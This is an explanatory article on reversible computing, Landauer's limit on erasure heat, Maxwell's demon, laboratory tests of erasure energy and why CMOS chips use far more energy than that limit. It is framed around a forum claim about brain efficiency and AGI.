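# Reversible computing and the efficiency ceiling of ordinary computers

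## What makes a computation reversible or irreversible?

In reversible computing, a machine can run every step of its work backward because each step's result determines the state before it. Ordinary computers discard information as they work, and physics sets a minimum amount of heat released per discarded bit. They may therefore face a hard limit on how much computing they can do per joule of energy. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the human brain is already near such a limit. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) would become feasible on ordinary machines only near the end of Moore's Law, when shrinking transistors further brings little gain.

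### Gates that lose their inputs

A bit is a choice between two values, 0 and 1. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes one or more bits as input and produces one or more bits as output by a fixed rule, and a modern processor contains billions of them. A truth table sets out a gate's rule in full, with one row for each possible input. The NOT gate has the shortest table of interest:

| Input | NOT |
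|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Anyone who sees the output of a NOT gate knows the input, so NOT is a reversible operation. The AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, behaves differently:

| a | b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AND operation is irreversible because its output does not always determine its inputs. An output of 1 can only have come from two 1s, but an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Overwriting a memory cell with 0 is also irreversible, since the cell holds 0 afterward whether it held 0 or 1 before. Ordinary arithmetic is irreversible too. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4, where the answer alone does not show whether the machine added 2 and 2 or 1 and 3.

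In *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information* (2017), the physicist Takahiro Sagawa calculates the information lost using Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the possible values. Four equally likely inputs to an AND gate carry 2 bits of entropy. The output is 0 for three of them, so it carries only about 0.81 bits, and the gate loses about 1.19 bits. Overwriting a random bit loses exactly 1 bit, and a NOT gate loses none.

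An operation is reversible if it is a one-to-one map, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. The same test applies to a whole computer if the full contents of its memory and registers are treated as a single state. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Charles Bennett, an IBM physicist who helped found the field, describes a computer as irreversible when two or more distinct logical states have a single successor. A reversible gate must have as many outputs as inputs, but having equal numbers does not make a gate reversible. A gate that computed a AND b and sent the answer out on two wires would have two inputs and two outputs, but it would be irreversible.

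### Computing AND without losing anything

Any irreversible operation becomes reversible if the machine keeps the input along with the result. Sagawa writes this as a map from (m, 0) to (m, C(m)), where m is the input, C is the operation, and 0 is the blank space that receives the result. The Toffoli and Fredkin gates do this with three input bits and three output bits.

The Toffoli gate passes its first two bits, a and b, through unchanged and flips the third bit when a and b are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as a AND b. Applying the gate again flips the third bit back under the same condition, so the gate is its own inverse.

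The Fredkin gate is a controlled swap. Its first bit, the control, passes through unchanged, and the other two change places when the control is 1. With inputs a, b and 0, in that order, the gate's third output is a AND b. If a is 0, nothing moves and the third output is 0. If a is 1, the swap moves b into third place.

| a | b | Toffoli output, third bit starting at 0 | Fredkin output, third bit starting at 0 |
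|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 0 **0** | 0 0 **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 1 **0** | 0 1 **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 0 **0** | 1 0 **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 1 **1** | 1 0 **1** |

The bold column shows the AND gate's answer, and the four outputs in each column all differ, so one can read the inputs back from any of them. Either gate alone is enough to build any logic circuit, given a supply of bits preset to 0 or 1, so reversibility does not restrict what a computer can calculate. However, every gate leaves extra bits behind, and wiping them would make the machine irreversible again. Bennett showed in 1973 that the machine can instead clear them by running the computation backward, a technique called uncomputation, which takes extra time or memory.

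### Logical and physical reversibility

So far "reversible" has meant logically reversible, which describes only the map from input 0s and 1s to output 0s and 1s. Physical reversibility also involves the atoms and electrons that represent those 0s and 1s, and the surroundings that receive the heat. A process is physically reversible if one can return both the system and its surroundings to their initial states, which is possible exactly when the process produces no net entropy. In Sagawa's notation, the entropy production is Σ = ΔS − Q/T, where ΔS is the change in the device's own entropy, Q is the heat it absorbs and T is the temperature, so physical reversibility means Σ = 0.

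Logical and physical irreversibility can each occur without the other. Erasing a random bit is logically irreversible, but if done very slowly it can be physically reversible. The erasure then releases kT ln 2 of heat to the surroundings, which is the least it can release on average (the Landauer limit). It produces no net entropy, and running it backward draws the heat back in and leaves the bit random again. The computer must still supply kT ln 2 of work for each such erasure. A NOT gate is logically reversible and has no such minimum, but on a real chip it wastes many thousands of times the Landauer limit.

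To save energy, a machine therefore needs both logical reversibility, which removes the minimum heat from discarding information, and gentle switching, which reduces the heat from abrupt switching. Neither property reduces the heat that the other addresses.

### How a chip stores a bit and loses its energy

Nearly all processors today use CMOS, a technology that pairs two kinds of transistor. One kind conducts when its input voltage is low, the other when it is high. In each gate, a "pull-up" network of the first kind connects the output to the power supply, and a "pull-down" network of the second kind connects it to ground. The inputs determine which network conducts. The output wire and the gates it feeds act as a capacitor, which stores electric charge. This capacitor represents a 1 when it is charged to the supply voltage and a 0 when it is empty.

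Suppose the output changes from 0 to 1. A charge of CV flows in, where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. The supply delivers all of that charge at voltage V and so does work CV². The capacitor ends up holding ½CV². The missing half has turned to heat in the transistor, because at the start of the change the whole supply voltage falls across it. One might hope to save energy with a better-conducting transistor, but the resistance R cancels. The current decays as (V/R)e^(−t/RC), and the heat is the integral of the current squared times R:

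∫ (V²/R) e^(−2t/RC) dt = (V²/R)(RC/2) = ½CV²

When the output later returns to 0, the stored charge flows to ground and the other half of the energy also becomes heat. A full cycle of charge and discharge thus dissipates about CV². *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026) uses this figure as its baseline for conventional chips. For a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) at 0.7 volts, the cycle dissipates about 0.5 femtojoules.

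A circuit's signal energy is the energy it uses to represent a bit, here ½CV². Physics does not require the circuit to dissipate this energy as heat. If the supply voltage rises gradually, the voltage across the transistor stays small, so little energy turns into heat, and most of the charge can flow back to the supply afterward. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

In a CMOS gate, the inputs only open and close switches, and the output draws its charge from the supply. Even a NOT gate, which has one input and one output, turns ½CV² to heat at every change. CMOS therefore does not fit the common explanation of computer heat given in American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017), that a gate which receives two units of bit-energy and delivers one must give off the other as heat.

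Mitchell Thornton, an electrical engineer at Southern Methodist University, makes a practical connection between the two kinds of reversibility in *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a program for converting ordinary circuits into energy-recovering ones. A circuit can recover the charge on a wire only through a conducting path that leads it back out, and that path exists only if the circuit can uncompute the bit. Discarding a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore causes a full CV² discharge, far above kT ln 2. On this account, designers have reason to care about logical reversibility long before their chips approach the Landauer limit.

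### The scale of the energies

The natural unit for these quantities is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which sets the energy scale of random thermal motion. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists also use the electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

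A signal's energy must be well above kT, or thermal noise will flip the signal. In *The Reversible Computing Question* (2006), Michael Frank, who led research on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, estimated that a switch that recovers none of its signal energy needs at least kT ln r, where r is the number of operations per error. For one error in 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, that is about 40 kT. Actual gates use much more. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) gives the minimum gate energy of the newest chips in 2022 and the signal energy that the industry's roadmap implies for a gate loaded with wires and other gates. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects published values for the energy used to switch a gate.

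| Energy | Joules | Electronvolts | Multiples of kT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.018 | 0.69 |
| Thermal energy, kT | 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.026 | 1 |
| Reliable switch without energy recovery (Frank) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 | 40 |
| Minimum gate energy, 2022 (Frank and Edwards) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 31 | 1,200 |
| Loaded logic signal, projected for about 2030 (Frank and Edwards) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1,250 | 48,000 |
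| Switching a present-day CMOS gate (Ho and colleagues) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 620 to 620,000 | 24,000 to 24 million |

How far chips are above the Landauer limit depends on which of these rows one uses. Thornton estimates the gap at about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The loaded signal projected for 2030 is about 70,000 times the limit, a little under five orders of magnitude. That is probably the better guide for the most advanced chips.

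Efficiency, measured in operations per joule, is the reciprocal of the energy per operation. A gate that uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch makes 5 × 10¹⁵ switches per joule. Useful arithmetic takes many switches and a lot of wiring. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for one 16-bit floating-point operation, or roughly 7 × 10¹² operations per joule. The energy per operation also depends on the number of bits, since multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far fewer gates than multiplying two 64-bit ones.

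### Three trends in chip efficiency

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes what the industry has achieved and does not follow from a physical principle. For decades, smaller transistors were also cheaper, faster and more efficient. Frank points out in *Throwing computing into reverse* (2017) that the profits from each generation paid for the next.

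Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, explains why the extra transistors did not overheat the chip. If every dimension and the supply voltage shrink by a factor s, capacitance falls by s and the square of the voltage by s², so the energy per switch falls by s³. The same area now holds s² times as many transistors, each switching s times as fast, so the heat per square millimeter stays the same. This ended around 2005 because switched-off transistors leaked too much current for voltages to keep falling in step with size. Chipmakers then held clock speeds to about 3 gigahertz to keep chips from overheating.

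Koomey's law describes the growth in computing's energy efficiency. Jonathan Koomey reported in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, or grown by a factor of about 80 per decade. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reexamined the data and found that the doubling time after 2000 had lengthened to about 2.6 years, or a factor of 14 per decade. American Scientist still gave a single doubling time of 1.6 years for the whole period since 1945, which hides the slowdown.

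The efficiency of some machines has risen faster than the slower rate. Frank and Edwards compare the supercomputers ASCI Red and Frontier, which led the world ranking in 1997 and 2022 respectively. Efficiency rose from 1.3 million to 52 billion 64-bit operations per joule, doubling every 1.6 years. But only a factor of about 200 came from lower energy per gate, which is a doubling about every 3.3 years. A similar factor came from better architecture, the way designers organize the gates.

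Gates are forecast to improve even more slowly. The chip industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), in *More Moore* (2020), set a target of cutting the energy per switch by over 30% with each generation but expected a cut of only about 11%. At that rate, the energy halves after six generations. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2025), in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, find that the lengths used to name the generations have kept shrinking for more than 45 years, while gains in speed and switching energy have slowed. These names no longer correspond to any physical length. For example, the transistor gate in IBM's "2 nm" process is 12 nanometers long.

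### What "non-exotic" leaves out

Cannell's claim about AGI applies only to "non-exotic, irreversible computers". Cannell concedes in a footnote to *Brain Efficiency* that an "exotic reversible or quantum computer" could be much more energy-efficient, and repeated the point in reply to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a critique on the same forum. The critique objected that the laws of thermodynamics alone set no such limit on computers in general.

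Non-exotic computers include present-day processors and graphics chips, brains, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by placing memory and computation together. The term excludes reversible machines, because they can avoid the Landauer limit and recover their signal energy, and quantum computers, whose basic operations are reversible until someone measures the result. It also excludes superconducting machines, whose wires carry current without resistance but need deep cooling. Cannell considers such wiring impractical for the foreseeable future.

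Whether a computer counts as ordinary or exotic depends on how its circuits handle energy, so a standard production line could make an exotic one. Adiabatic CMOS, for example, uses the same kinds of transistor as an ordinary processor, but a chip that recovered its charge and computed reversibly would still count as exotic.

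## Why must erasing a bit release heat?

Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a memory cell into one. Under the microscopic laws of physics, however, two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. Some trace of the old bit must therefore leave the cell, and it normally ends up as heat, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum amount of heat in 1961.

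### Landauer's derivation

A simple model of a memory cell is a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them, which physicists call a double-well potential. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right one. Its entropy is S = −k Σ p ln p, where the p are the probabilities of its possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is Shannon's formula in physical units, and one bit of entropy equals k ln 2. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the limit from the second law of thermodynamics:

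1. Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either valley. Its entropy is k ln 2.
2. After the erasure, the particle is certainly in the left valley. Its entropy is zero, so it has fallen by k ln 2.
3. The total entropy of the cell and its surroundings cannot fall on average. The surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2.

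At 300 kelvin the minimum is 1.381 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts.

Counting microscopic arrangements gives the same result. Suppose each logical state covers W arrangements of the cell's atoms. A random bit could then be in any of 2W arrangements, and because the laws of physics are one-to-one, these must lead to 2W different end states. After erasure, the cell holds 0 and has only W possible arrangements, so the number of possible arrangements of the surroundings must double, which raises their entropy by k ln 2.

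The same reasoning applies to any operation. *Fundamental Energy Limits and Reversible Computing Revisited* (Frank, 2017) gives the minimum entropy a device must eject as the entropy of its initial logical states minus that of its final ones. An AND gate that overwrites its two random inputs loses 1.19 bits, so it must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 kelvin. An erasure that succeeds only with probability p leaves some entropy in the cell, which lowers the minimum heat to kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. At 95% success, this is 0.49 kT instead of 0.69 kT.

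Cooling the computer lowers T but saves no energy overall. Even an ideal refrigerator that removes kT ln 2 of heat from a cold chip must release more heat than that into the room, and the total released equals the limit at room temperature.

### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

Most physicists also use Landauer's result to resolve a nineteenth-century puzzle. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, that operates a door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. The resulting temperature difference could drive an engine, so the demon would turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids.

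In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box containing one molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle, observes which half holds the molecule, and attaches a weight so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition toward the empty half. A single molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V. As it expands slowly from half the box to the whole volume V₀, it does work

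∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2, integrating from V₀/2 to V₀

and draws the same amount of heat from the surroundings. The box is then back in its initial state, and the demon can start again.

Later physicists, among them Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor, thought that the demon's observation must dissipate energy. Charles Bennett showed that it need not, because writing a result into a blank memory is reversible. But the memory then holds L or R at random and must be erased before the next cycle, which takes at least as much work as the engine produced.

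| Step | Work gained | Demon's memory | Entropy gained by the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the partition | 0 | blank | 0 |
| Record the molecule's side | 0 | L or R | 0 |
| Let the molecule expand | kT ln 2 | L or R | −k ln 2 |
| Erase the memory | −kT ln 2 at best | blank | k ln 2 at least |
| Whole cycle | 0 at best | blank | 0 at least |

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton designed a demon that seems to avoid the erasure. It follows a program with two branches, and its memory starts at L. If the molecule is on the left, the demon runs the engine and its memory stays at L. If the molecule is on the right, the demon runs the engine and then changes a bit it knows to be R back to L. Each branch is reversible, and neither erases an unknown bit. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett replies that both branches lead back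 to the same first instruction. Once they meet, nothing in the machine shows which branch it followed, so two logical states have become one, and this merging releases the heat. A program can therefore lose information when its branches merge as well as when it overwrites memory.

Bennett concedes more to another objection from Earman and Norton. They argue that if the demon obeys the second law, physicists need no further principle to rule it out, and if it does not, no principle about information can stop it. Bennett therefore defends Landauer's result mainly as an explanation of how the demon fails. The result also corrects the belief, held by several eminent physicists, that every act of measuring, copying or computing dissipates about kT of energy.

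### Why computed bits are not random

Slowly erasing a random bit is physically reversible, but the bits a computer discards are hardly ever random in the required sense. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, traces the permanent loss from erasure to correlations. A computed bit depends on other bits in the machine, and erasing it without regard to those bits destroys the correlation.

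Suppose X is a random bit and Y is a copy of it. Each looks random by itself, but the pair can only be 00 or 11, so together they carry one bit of entropy. Their mutual information is also one bit, from I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H is the Shannon entropy. If the machine erases Y without using X, one bit of entropy passes to the surroundings. Running the erasure backward puts a new random bit into Y, which matches X only by chance.

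| | H(X) | H(Y) | Mutual information | Total entropy H(X,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is a copy of X | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After erasing Y and running the erasure backward | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 2 bits |

Total entropy has risen by k ln 2, no matter how slowly the machine worked. Frank proves that the increase is always at least the mutual information that the discarded bit shared with the rest of the system. Every bit in a deterministic computer except the inputs is a function of other bits, so discarding one as if it were random raises total entropy by all the entropy it appears to have on its own.

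The correlation also makes it possible to avoid the loss. If Y equals X, the instruction y := y − x clears Y to 0, and y := y + x restores it. Because the operation is reversible, there is no minimum amount of heat it must release. Uncomputation applies the same idea to bits that depend on others in more complicated ways.

Erasure also wastes energy when a bit is more predictable than the erasing mechanism allows for. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) note in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* that a fixed mechanism designed for evenly distributed bits releases kT ln 2 of heat per bit on any input, even in the slow limit. If 90% of the bits are 0, their entropy is only 0.33k each, so a mechanism designed for that distribution could release just 0.33 kT per bit. The other 0.37 kT is called the mismatch cost. If a bit's value is certain, the whole kT ln 2 is wasted. Bennett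 compares erasing such a bit to letting a gas expand to twice its volume without doing any work, then using work to compress it again.

### The extra cost of speed

A device can reach the Landauer limit only by erasing infinitely slowly. For a particle in a liquid, where friction dominates the motion, the least average work for an erasure that lasts a time τ is

W = kT(ln 2 + B/τ)

The constant B is roughly the time the particle would take to diffuse from the 0 position to the 1 position. Theorists have proved this formula for erasures that leave the particle in equilibrium. If the particle is allowed to end out of equilibrium, B can be up to four times smaller for fast erasures.

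Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, 2026) studied a memory with much less friction, a tiny vibrating beam in air. The formula held when an erasure lasted much longer than the beam's relaxation time of about 2 milliseconds, but the work required for faster erasures could grow more slowly than the formula predicts. A very fast erasure leaves no time for heat to escape, so squeezing the beam's possible states into half the space doubles its temperature. This takes an average of kT of work instead of kT ln 2, and the heat flows out afterward.

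### Laboratory tests

Landauer's prediction went untested for about 50 years, partly because 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure directly. Experimenters instead track a particle's position and calculate the work from the known forces on it.

A group in Lyon and its collaborators published the first test in 2012, and Bérut and colleagues later described it in full. The memory was a silica bead in water, and the bead was 2 micrometers across. A laser beam switching rapidly between two spots about 1 micrometer apart created the two valleys. The hill between them was initially more than 8 kT high, so the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it unaided. The experimenters lowered the hill to 2.2 kT, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead toward the 0 side, and raised the hill again. Half of the runs started on each side, and all followed the same procedure.

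Slower erasures released less heat on average. A fit to the data gave 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasure, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. Each measured point had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. Landauer's limit applies only to the average, and some individual runs released less heat than the limit or absorbed heat because thermal motion happened to carry the bead the right way.

This first test had some weaknesses. The bead ended on the correct side in at most about 95% of runs, and the headline figure is an average of only the successful runs. The group also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the hill, which was estimated from simulations at about 10% of the limit.

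Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer removed most of these problems in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). They photographed a 200-nanometer fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, calculated the force that a chosen landscape would exert on it, and applied that force with electrodes. This gave them full control over the shape of the valleys and let them use a hill 13 kT high, enough for complete erasure. The work for infinitely slow erasure came to 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

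They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the hill in the same way without tilting the landscape, so that the particle ended on either side at random. This cycle erased nothing, because the particle had two possible states both before and after it, and the energy required in the slow limit was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the more informative half of the experiment because it ties the energy requirement to the loss of a state rather than to the handling of the particle.

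The beam that Barros and colleagues used is much faster, vibrating about 1,090 times a second. A feedback circuit applies electrical forces that create the two valleys. In earlier work, the group had matched the Landauer limit to within 1% with erasures of about 0.2 seconds. In 2026 they used machine learning to find better ways of moving the valleys. For an erasure lasting one vibration, about 0.9 milliseconds, the learned method needed a quarter of the work of the simple method and still erased reliably.

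| Test | Memory | Cost of very slow erasure | Erasure time at which speed adds 1 kT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | Bead in a laser trap | 0.72 kT | 8 seconds |
| Jun and colleagues | Particle in a feedback trap | 0.71 kT | 20 seconds |
| Barros and colleagues | Vibrating beam | 0.69 kT | 4 milliseconds |

Even the beam is about a million times slower than a processor with a clock speed of 1 gigahertz.

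### An electronic memory that misses the limit

Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested a DRAM cell, the type most computers use for main memory. The cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. A transistor connects the capacitor to a wire, the bitline, whose voltage sets the charge. The researchers, at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, built a silicon cell with a second transistor beside it that could detect single electrons. They ran 1,998 cycles at 300 kelvin and calculated the heat from each electron's hop.

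The cell released more heat than the Landauer limit even when the erasure was effectively infinitely slow. The bead had two valleys to rest in, but a capacitor has only one, and the bitline voltage sets where its lowest point lies. When that voltage is halfway between the values for 0 and 1, a stored 0 or 1 sits partway up one side of the valley. When the erasure begins, the charge slides to the bottom and releases the same extra energy as heat no matter how slowly it slides.

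A more reliable cell needs more widely separated charges, which slide further. *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss as ½kTz² for a cell whose charge can take many values, where z is the distance from the midpoint to the average stored charge, measured in standard deviations of the thermal noise. An error rate of one in 1,000 requires a z of about 3.1, which gives a loss of 4.8 kT, about seven times the Landauer limit.

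The loss disappears if adding one electron takes much more energy than kT. The capacitor then holds either no extra electrons or one, and behaves like a cell with two valleys. The tested device needed 8.2 millielectronvolts per electron, about a third of kT at room temperature. According to the model, the device would approach the Landauer limit below about 25 kelvin. To do so at room temperature, a cell would need a capacitance of less than 10⁻¹⁸ farads, and a bit stored as a single electron would be harder to read.

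The NTT group expects the same constraint to apply widely in electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors. But the constraint depends on the circuit treating both stored values alike. A circuit that had a copy of the bit could first match the bitline to the stored charge and then change the two together slowly. The energy this would save is several times the Landauer limit and is an example of Frank's point about correlated bits.

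### Norton's objections

Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued since 2005 that no one has properly proved Landauer's principle. He objects, among other things, that the usual derivation confuses two kinds of probability. When the hill is low, the particle wanders between the valleys, and k ln 2 is ordinary thermodynamic entropy. But the particle stays in one valley once the hill is high, and the probability of ½ then reflects only our ignorance of which valley it is in. A cell that holds 1 has no more thermal entropy than a cell that holds 0, so Norton sees no reason why resetting it must lower any entropy.

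The philosopher James Ladyman and three co-authors offered a new proof in 2007. They joined the erasure to a cycle like Szilard's and argued that an erasure costing less than kT ln 2 on average would let the whole cycle turn heat into work. Norton answered that this proof was unsound too, because the ideal processes it permits could be combined to break the second law. Ladyman and Katie Robertson defended the proof, and they review the exchange in *Going Round in Circles* (2014).

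A more direct proof from statistical mechanics avoids most of this dispute. It assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the cell, and that the two then evolve together under one-to-one laws. It follows that

Q/T = ΔS + I + D

where ΔS is the entropy that the cell loses, I is the correlation that builds up between the cell and its surroundings, and D measures how far the surroundings end from equilibrium. Neither I nor D can be negative, so Q is at least TΔS. The proof needs no ideal reversible processes. Nor does it matter whether the probability of ½ describes a wandering particle or a batch of cells, half holding 0 and half holding 1. A single fixed procedure has to reset both kinds, and the bound concerns the heat averaged over them.

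Norton's other objection concerns thermal fluctuations. In *All Shook Up* (2013), Norton regards them as the best answer to Maxwell's demon. This follows the physicist Marian Smoluchowski, who observed in 1912 that fluctuations would disrupt any machine small enough to sort molecules. They also disrupt computers built from molecular parts. A nearly reversible process has almost no net push in either direction, so it drifts backward about as readily as forward. In *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2010), Norton calculates that making the end state about 20 times as probable as the start takes 3 kT of free energy and creates at least 3k of entropy, compared with Landauer's minimum of 0.69k for erasure. *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* concludes that fluctuations prevent any thermodynamically reversible process from reaching completion. On this view, even a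 NOT gate must create more entropy than Landauer's minimum for erasure.

Bennett uses the same mathematics, in which a mechanism that dissipates an energy E runs backward with probability e^(−E/kT). For computing, it matters how often a machine must dissipate this energy. In Bennett's clocked machines, one external mechanism drives the whole system through its steps. If that mechanism had to create 30k of entropy to move forward reliably, and each movement operated a million gates, that would be 0.00003k per gate. Norton accepts that the entropy needed to suppress the fluctuations is negligible by macroscopic standards. The no-go result therefore seems to set a minimum entropy increase for each separately driven process, and a computer can spread that increase over many logic operations.

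The experiments cannot settle this point because they measure only the work done on the particle. Jun and colleagues lit their particle with a 5-milliwatt laser, which emits about 0.075 joules in 15 seconds, more than 10¹⁹ times the Landauer limit. Their control shows that the particle itself can go through a cycle with far less than 3 kT of work, but not how little energy the equipment could use.

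These objections don't weaken the lower bound on erasure. If Norton is right about fluctuations, computing dissipates more heat than Landauer's principle implies, and no irreversible machine gets below kT ln 2 per bit. His objection applies instead to reversible computing, and to Frank's claim that it has no known minimum dissipation that holds for every technology. But even if every reversible operation had to create 30k of entropy, it would dissipate only 30 kT, less than a thousandth of the signal energy projected for ordinary logic circuits around 2030.

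## Why do ordinary chips use far more than the Landauer limit?

The signal energy projected for a loaded logic gate around 2030 is about 70,000 times the Landauer limit. Part of this excess keeps bits reliable. The rest comes from the voltage transistors need, the capacitance of the wires between them, and the many transistors involved in each useful operation.

### The energy that keeps a bit reliable

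Thermal motion can flip a bit if too little energy holds it in place. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, modeled a switch as one electron and two wells with an energy barrier between them. A transistor fits this description. Its two ends, the source and the drain, are the wells, and the channel between them is the barrier, whose height depends on the gate voltage. The electron has enough thermal energy to cross a barrier of height E with probability p = e^(−E/kT). To hold errors down to a probability p, the barrier must therefore be at least

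E = kT ln(1/p)

Suppose a chip has a billion gates that each switch a billion times a second. It makes 10²⁵ switches in about four months. To make only about one error in that time, it needs an error probability p of 10⁻²⁵ per switch, which requires an energy barrier of kT ln 10²⁵, or about 58 kT. That is 1.5 electronvolts, about 83 times the Landauer limit. Each further tenfold reduction in p adds only 2.3 kT to the barrier.

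At p = ½ the formula gives kT ln 2, which Zhirnov and colleagues identify with Landauer's result. The values are equal, but the formula gives the height of a barrier so low that the electron's position no longer distinguishes 0 from 1, while Landauer's result is the heat from erasing a random bit, whatever the height of the barrier.

The formula also covers only electrons that go over the barrier, but electrons can tunnel through a thin one. Zhirnov and colleagues find that tunneling matters once the barrier is narrower than about 5 nanometers. Below that width, a narrower switch needs a higher barrier to keep the same error rate.

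In *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005), Frank argued that error-correcting codes do not get around the rule, because the energy needed for a given reliability does not depend on how the machine encodes the bit. But in 2017 he called the rule conventional wisdom that no one had rigorously proved in general. It is a good estimate for ordinary switches, but it is less well established than Landauer's limit.

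Reliability thus explains a factor of 83 out of 70,000. A factor of more than 800 remains.

### Energy present and energy lost

The circuit needs the 58 kT while it holds the bit, but that energy need not become heat when the bit changes. Ordinary gates lose it as heat because they move the charge abruptly. Adiabatic switching moves the charge gradually. When a charge Q moves steadily through a resistance R over a time t, the loss is Q²R/t, so a slower change loses less, and this formula has no lower limit above zero.

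Zhirnov and Cavin at first rejected this distinction. In *Comment on ‘Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata’* (2007), they argued that raising or lowering a barrier means charging or discharging a capacitor, and that every real circuit has some resistance, so each switch would dissipate energy in proportion to the barrier's height. Craig Lent, an electrical engineer at the University of Notre Dame, replied by comparing circuits to heat engines. All engines have friction, which engineers can keep reducing, but the Carnot limit on an engine's efficiency would remain even without friction. Lent considered resistance, like friction, "inevitable but not fundamental". His argument was stronger, because the loss depends on how quickly the charge moves as well as its amount.

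Zhirnov and Cavin later accepted much of the point. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni, in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations* (2014), compared three ways of moving a particle from one well to the other:

- A strong, constant push drags the particle over the barrier. It does far more work than necessary, and friction turns the surplus into heat.
- Lowering the barrier first allows a much weaker push. But the particle then wanders between both wells, and confining it to one again takes at least kT ln 2.
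- Reshaping the landscape slowly, so that the particle stays near the bottom of a well throughout, has no minimum cost.

They attribute the loss of the barrier energy in electronic devices to "technological reasons". In *Fundamental energy limits in the physics of small-scale binary switches* (2014), Gammaitoni, Chiuchiú and colleagues likewise concluded that the minimum energy depends on the switching procedure, and tested this in simulations of a tiny magnetic switch.

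### Why the voltage stays high

The energy on a capacitor grows with the square of the voltage, so a lower supply voltage would save a great deal. Transistors prevent this because they do not turn off sharply. Electrons in a nearly closed transistor must climb the barrier with their own thermal energy, and lowering it by kT ln 10 lets ten times as many across. Dividing by the electron's charge q gives the change in gate voltage:

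(kT/q) ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at room temperature

Engineers call this figure the subthreshold slope, and 60 millivolts per decade is the best an ordinary transistor can do. In practice the slope may be 90 millivolts, because some of the gate voltage is lost in the silicon beneath the gate.

Logic gates work only if their "on" current is sufficiently larger than their "off" current. Signals weaken as they pass along a chain of gates, so each gate must restore them. To do this, it must turn a small change at its input into a larger change at its output. For an ideal inverter (a NOT gate), this amplification is e^(qV/2kT) − 1 at supply voltage V. It reaches 1 when V is 2(kT/q) ln 2, or 36 millivolts, where the on current is only four times the off current. Below that voltage, a long chain of gates loses the difference between 0 and 1.

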